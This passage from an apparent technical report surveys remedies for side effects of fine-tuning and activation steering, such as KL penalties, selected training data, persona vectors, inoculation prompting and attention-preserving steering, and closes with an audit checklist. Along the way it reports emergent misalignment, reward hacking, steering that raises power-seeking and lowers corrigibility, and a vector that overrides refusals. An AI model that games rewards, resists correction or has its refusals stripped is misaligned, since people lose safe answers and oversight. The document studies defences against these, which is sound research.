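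In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), restricting certain internal features during harmful fine-tuning prevented misalignment for one pass through the data, but misalignment emerged with longer training. It emerged even when the experimenters froze all the layers after the restricted one, so the model didn't need to change those layers to get round the restriction. The training data still rewarded the bad behaviour, as it did for the narrow medical models that drifted towards broad misalignment. None of these experiments shows that a realigned model becomes misaligned again when later training is harmless.

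Even training meant to remove a persona can leave it available to prompts. Li and colleagues tried several standard unlearning methods to remove an impolite persona from Llama 3.1 8B. One method made the model much less likely to repeat its old impolite answers word for word, but raised the forgetting score only from 5.3 to 8.5 out of 100, because the model wrote different impolite answers when a prompt asked for that manner. Two other methods scored above 70, but the quality of the model's answers fell to about 1 out of 100, so these methods had mostly destroyed its ability to answer at all.

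## Ways to reduce side effects and what they cost

Developers can limit side effects while training or steering a model. The best methods remove most of the measured damage and keep most of the intended change, but a method that works in one setting can fail in another. For example, one of the strongest protections against emergent misalignment in supervised fine-tuning stopped a model from improving at arithmetic in reinforcement learning.

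### Penalising drift from the original model

The most common safeguard in training is a KL penalty, which charges the model for moving away from its original next-token probabilities. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual form in reinforcement learning, where a second model scores each answer:

$$r = r_{\text{score}} - \lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the penalty's weight. Developers use the answers the model writes during training to estimate the divergence. For each token, they subtract the logarithm of the original model's probability from the logarithm of the new model's. If the new model gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the original gave it 0.1, that token adds ln 5, or about 1.61. The penalty is therefore heaviest where the new model assigns a high probability to text that was unlikely under the original. A larger $\lambda$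 preserves more of the original behaviour, but training may take more steps.

A KL penalty limits wanted changes as well as unwanted ones, so it matters which text developers compute it on. The penalty that kept bad medical advice from spreading to other subjects was computed only on those subjects, and the model still learned the bad advice. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, computed it on the fine-tuning data itself, so it also limited what the model learned from that data. To measure this effect, they created an algebra task in which the arithmetic operators swap meanings. On the three levels with swapped operators, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy, while fine-tuning with the penalty stayed at 0% or 1%. On a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, the penalty didn't reduce accuracy,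 which was 44.6% with it and 41.6% without.

The choice of training method can also limit drift. Lambert argues that reinforcement learning tends to preserve existing abilities better than SFT because the model learns from answers it wrote itself. In a navigation experiment he describes, models were trained with directions such as "north" and then tested with "left" and "right". Reinforcement learning raised their accuracy per step from 80.8% to 91.8%, while SFT cut it to 1.3%. But the experiment tested spatial reasoning, not misalignment, and reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers still made o3-mini misaligned.

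### Mixing in other data

Developers can instead add examples of the behaviour they want to keep, as Nie and colleagues did with the unchanged ratings in their survey data. In an early case described by Lambert, InstructGPT's developers mixed ordinary pretraining text into reinforcement learning to reverse drops in the model's scores on standard language tests.

Kaczér and colleagues looked for the examples that would work best against emergent misalignment. They started with a public set of harmless requests and good answers, and gave each example a score:

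$$s = \frac{L_{\text{mis}} - L_{\text{orig}}}{L_{\text{orig}} + \varepsilon}$$

$L_{\text{orig}}$ is the original model's loss on the answer, $L_{\text{mis}}$ is the average loss of several deliberately misaligned models, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. If the original model's loss is 1.0 and the misaligned models' average is 1.5, the score is about 0.5. An answer that the original and misaligned models predict equally well scores zero, and training on it does little to discourage misalignment. Refusals had made the models' later answers less coherent, so Kaczér and colleagues removed them. They then added the highest-scoring examples, amounting to only 5%, to the fine-tuning data.

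### Supplying the unwanted trait during training

Two other remedies deliberately add the unwanted trait during training, so that training shifts the weights less towards it. The first, from *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), uses a persona vector, which is a steering vector for a character trait. To get the vector for "evil", the experimenters have the model answer the same questions under an evil system prompt and a helpful one, then average the difference in activations. They add this vector at one layer throughout training and remove it afterwards.

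Suppose fitting bad medical advice requires a shift of 3 units along the evil direction. Normally, the weights learn this shift and the model keeps it in later conversations. If the vector already supplies 3 units during training, the weights don't need to learn any shift in that direction, and the model returns to zero when the vector is removed. If the vector supplies 5 units, the weights learn a shift of −2 to compensate.

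Inoculation prompting does the same with words. Every training example includes an instruction to show the unwanted trait, such as "You are an evil, malicious assistant." The model can then learn to associate the bad answers with the instruction, which developers leave out when they deploy the model.

### The remedies side by side

Kaczér and colleagues tested all of these remedies on Qwen2.5 7B, along with LDIFS, a penalty on changes to the model's activations. They fine-tuned the model separately on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice, then asked it the general questions from the original work on emergent misalignment. The figures below are averages over the four datasets. The last column shows how well the model learned the narrow habit, which a good remedy should not change.

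| Remedy | Misaligned answers, general questions | Incoherent answers, general questions | Bad answers on the training subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| LDIFS | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% |
| Persona vector | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
| Random good examples | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| Selected good examples | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

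Selected examples worked best at matched strength because they removed about 95% of the misalignment without weakening the target. The KL penalty and the persona vector also weakened the target, but this explains only part of the drop in misalignment. With the KL penalty, bad answers on the training subject fell by 46%, while misaligned answers elsewhere fell by 92%. The persona vector's effect on the target varied with the data. It hardly affected how well the model learned to write insecure code, but it cut bad legal answers from 22.7% to 3.9%.

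The inoculation prompt was the weakest of the remedies that had any effect, though it worked better in a 32-billion-parameter model. Kaczér and colleagues used a single fixed sentence for the prompt but tuned the strength of most other methods first. Each dataset's score comes from a single training run, so small differences between the leading methods mean little.

The ranking changed in reinforcement learning. Without any remedy, Qwen2.5 3B improved from 66.3% to 90.7% on arithmetic problems. With a persona vector, it stayed at 66.0% at low strength and fell to 38.3% at high strength, probably because a model in reinforcement learning writes its own answers while the vector is active, so a strong vector degrades the attempts it learns from. The KL penalty lowered accuracy by 3 points, while the inoculation prompt and the added examples did not reduce it.

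All of these remedies take little compute. Computing a persona vector takes less than an hour on one graphics processor, and the selected examples add about 5% to training, plus a one-time scoring of the candidates. It is harder to know the side effect in advance, which these remedies require. Scoring the examples, for instance, requires models that already have the problem. Misaligned advice models helped select data that protected against insecure code, but nobody has tried the method on a side effect such as flattery or a loss of interest in other values.

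### Does inoculation remove a trait or hide it?

A model that always trains with the same prompt may learn to behave differently when that prompt is present. Everything it learned would then weaken without the prompt, including the trait developers wanted, so a test without the prompt would overstate the protection from inoculation. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) credits Riché and Warncke with the argument that this explains part of inoculation's effect.

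The most direct evidence comes from training with prompts unrelated to the trait, such as a fact about Venus. In several experiments, these prompts also suppressed traits the model had just learned, although in one they strengthened them. Rewording the inoculation prompt thousands of ways usually brought back some of the wanted trait, but often some of the unwanted trait too. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) likewise found that inoculation protects better with fewer distinct prompts, which would make sense if the model relies on recognising a familiar prompt.

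Similar wording can also bring the trait back. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) marked unsafe training data with an invented "quarantine" token. Misaligned behaviour returned under prompts that resembled the training prompt, and often even under prompts that negated it. The strength of this effect varied widely between training runs. The model had partly learned to react to the token rather than to the sentence's meaning.

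However, the objection can't explain the whole effect, because it matters what the prompt asks for. According to *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), inoculation works best when the prompt strongly brings out the unwanted trait before training, and becomes unreliable when the model can't or won't show it. The paper's alternative is to train a LoRA adapter on the unwanted trait, attach it during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. This works for traits that a prompt can't produce, and users can't add the adapter through a chat as they could a prompt. In reinforcement learning, inoculation protects only partly against reward hacking (scoring well by cheating), as *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* notes.

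Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, reduced the dependence on the prompt by not using it everywhere. They trained models on six pairs of wanted and unwanted traits, such as writing in French and writing in capitals, or giving historical context and giving dangerous sports advice. Most examples showed both traits, but 5% showed only the wanted one. The procedure had three steps:

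1. Repeat the clean examples until they fill 25% of the training.
2. Pair them with varied prompts that don't ask for the unwanted trait.
3. Put the inoculation prompt on all the other examples.

In all six pairs, the unwanted trait leaked into ordinary conversations less than with standard inoculation. The models also kept more of the wanted trait on average. Repeating the clean examples under the inoculation prompt helped less, so the varied prompts account for part of the gain.

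The difficulty is finding clean examples. Leakage rose substantially when mixed examples ended up in the clean set, but putting clean examples in the mixed set did little harm. Users can also still get the unwanted trait by asking for it. Replacing half of the bad answers under the inoculation prompt with good ones roughly halved this effect. If the study assistant's training answers played down prizes but also discouraged revision, the company would need a small, carefully checked set of answers that played down prizes without discouraging revision.

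### Steering only a few prompt tokens

Steering every token disturbs the model throughout its answer. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* trains a vector that is applied only to a few tokens at the start and end of the prompt, and learns the steering strength along with the direction. The table shows accuracy on school arithmetic when each method is also used to add an unrelated concept to the answer. The score in brackets, from 0 to 2, combines how clearly the concept appears with the answer's relevance and fluency.

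| Model | Unsteered | Prompt | Vector on all tokens | Vector on a few prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 79.0% | 61.0% (1.03) | 10.7% (0.66) | 50.5% (0.36) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93.0% | 88.6% (1.33) | 8.6% (0.64) | 68.4% (0.49) |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 97.0% | 93.4% (1.47) | 6.6% (0.75) | 78.2% (1.04) |

Steering a few prompt tokens lowered accuracy by 19 to 29 points, compared with 68 to 90 for steering every token. On the Gemma models, part of this advantage may come from weaker steering, because these prompts were about a thousand tokens long and the combined score also fell. On Qwen, the prompt-only vector did better on both measures. An ordinary prompt did best on every model, but it was the easiest to override with user instructions to avoid the concept.

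The method needs its own training. Engineers can't just apply an average-difference vector such as CAA's to fewer tokens, because the best direction changes when they steer fewer tokens.

### Protecting attention

Luo and colleagues claim that steering damages reasoning by drawing attention away from important tokens, and they base their remedy on this claim. The remedy applies to vectors added to attention queries instead of to the residual stream. Such a vector doesn't change the relative attention two tokens receive if it is perpendicular to the difference between their keys.

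Removing every effect on this balance would also remove the steering. When Luo and colleagues took out the directions behind just 20% of the variation in keys, the target behaviour largely disappeared. They therefore protected only the attention that matters most for ordinary tasks:

1. Run the unsteered model on sample tasks and find, for each attention head, the smallest set of tokens that receives 80% of the attention.
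2. Subtract the keys of the remaining tokens from the keys of these important ones, and find the main directions in the differences.
3. Remove those directions from the steering vector, but only in the 20% of heads where the vector would disturb attention most.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. The two behaviours are scored from 1 to 4, and corrigibility means willingness to accept correction.

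| Intervention | Power-seeking | Corrigibility | Science questions | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.83 | 1.94 | 66.3% | 75.2% |
| LoRA | 2.31 | 2.68 | 38.5% | 29.0% |
| Query vector | 2.55 | 3.22 | 34.2% | 22.5% |
| Query vector with protected attention | 2.51 | 3.19 | 65.0% | 66.6% |

Because the two vectors are almost equally strong, this is unusually clear evidence that much of the damage from steering is avoidable. The remedy still lowers arithmetic performance by 8.6 points. It also helps in long documents. With 16,000 tokens of text, the unprotected vector reduced accuracy at finding a hidden fact from 97.8% to 72.6%, while the protected one reduced it to 88.2%.

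This correction takes little preparation, since 250 sample tasks were enough to recover much of the lost ability. Its main limit is that it doesn't carry over directly to CAA and similar methods, which change the residual stream and so affect keys, values and MLPs as well as queries.

### Choosing the least disruptive change

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, work on the activations more generally. They fix how closely the steered vector $x$ must point towards the target and keep its length the same as that of the original vector $h$. Among the vectors that meet both conditions, their method, COAST, looks for the one with the smallest value of

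$$D = (x-h)^{\top}\,\Sigma\,(x-h)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ measures how strongly ordinary text uses each direction. Suppose that ordinary activations have an average square of 9 along one coordinate and 1 along another, with no correlation between them. Moving an activation one unit then carries a penalty of 9 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second. COAST moves activations along directions with a lower penalty where possible.

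For Qwen2.5 14B, the correlation between $D$ and accuracy was stronger than −0.9 on each of six benchmarks. This overstates how well $D$ predicts side effects, because the data points come from different steering strengths, and stronger steering both raises $D$ and lowers accuracy. $D$ also concerns directions in the activations, not behaviours.

With a vector that overrides refusals, COAST kept accuracy up to 20% higher than plain addition did at the same success rate. Most of that gain seems to come from preserving the length of the activations, which a simple rotation towards the target also does. Across four models, COAST's average accuracy was within 0.3 points of the rotation's, and its average success rate ranged from 0.7 points lower to 2.1 points higher. COAST's extra calculation slowed the models by only 0.9% to 4%.

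### Steering only the tokens that need it

A vector can also leave tokens alone when they already point the right way. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* trains a classifier to separate honest from dishonest activations. Let $v$ be the honesty direction with length 1, $\rho = h \cdot v$ a token's position along it, and $m$ the boundary between the two groups. One of the paper's methods mirrors dishonest tokens across the boundary:

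$$h' = h + 2\alpha(m-\rho)\,v \quad \text{if } \rho < m$$

With a boundary of 1 and a strength of 1, a token at −2 moves to 4, a token at 0.9 moves only to 1.1, and a token at 2 does not move. A second method moves every token below the boundary to the same target position.

In the Llama 3.3 70B model misaligned by risky financial advice, the honesty vector lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 40.7% to 24.2% with the fixed target and to 20.8% with mirroring. So a vector for one trait reduced broader misalignment by about half at best.

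The loss in accuracy depends on whether the boundary separates the tokens that need steering from those that don't. On the original Llama model, honesty steering lowered MMLU accuracy from 82.2% to 78.9% with mirroring and to 65.8% with the fixed target. A constant vector lowered it by about 13 points, slightly less than the fixed target did. Many neutral tokens in exam questions fell below the honesty boundary, so the method steered them too. On Qwen3.6 27B, the fixed target lowered accuracy by less than a point. In longer conversations, the models repeated themselves less with either selective method than with constant steering.

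### Choosing and auditing an intervention

No remedy protects against every side effect, so a developer has to test the final combination of model, intervention and intervention strength. For the study assistant, the company could proceed as follows.

1. Try a prompt first. It should name only the values that matter, and say which one to play down. A prompt is easy to undo and usually does the least damage to arithmetic and text quality. If it is too weak, adding a vector or a LoRA adapter will strengthen the change, but probably at some cost in reasoning.
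2. Set the strength needed. The company should decide how much less its written advice should stress marks and prizes, then raise the strength until the advice changes that much and no further. It also needs a floor for text quality. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* accepted only settings that kept at least 90% of the normal coherence score. A check on fresh questions shows whether the chosen setting holds up.
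3. Measure everything else at that same strength. This includes each of the other values separately, refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, and problems that require written working. Two runs of the unmodified assistant show how much of the difference is noise. With steering, a forecast of the likely side effects can help decide what to test first.
4. Test in other contexts. The assistant should face other school subjects, other languages and conversations as long as its pupils actually have. After fine-tuning, the tests should include prompts that resemble the training data, in both wording and format, and prompts that ask for the unwanted trait directly.
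5. Remove the intervention and test again, both in a new conversation and in one that was already under way. For steering, the company should compare answers with the old key-value cache and with a rebuilt one. If it can't detach a weight update and retrains the model instead, it should repeat the tests from step 4, because retraining can hide a side effect without removing it.
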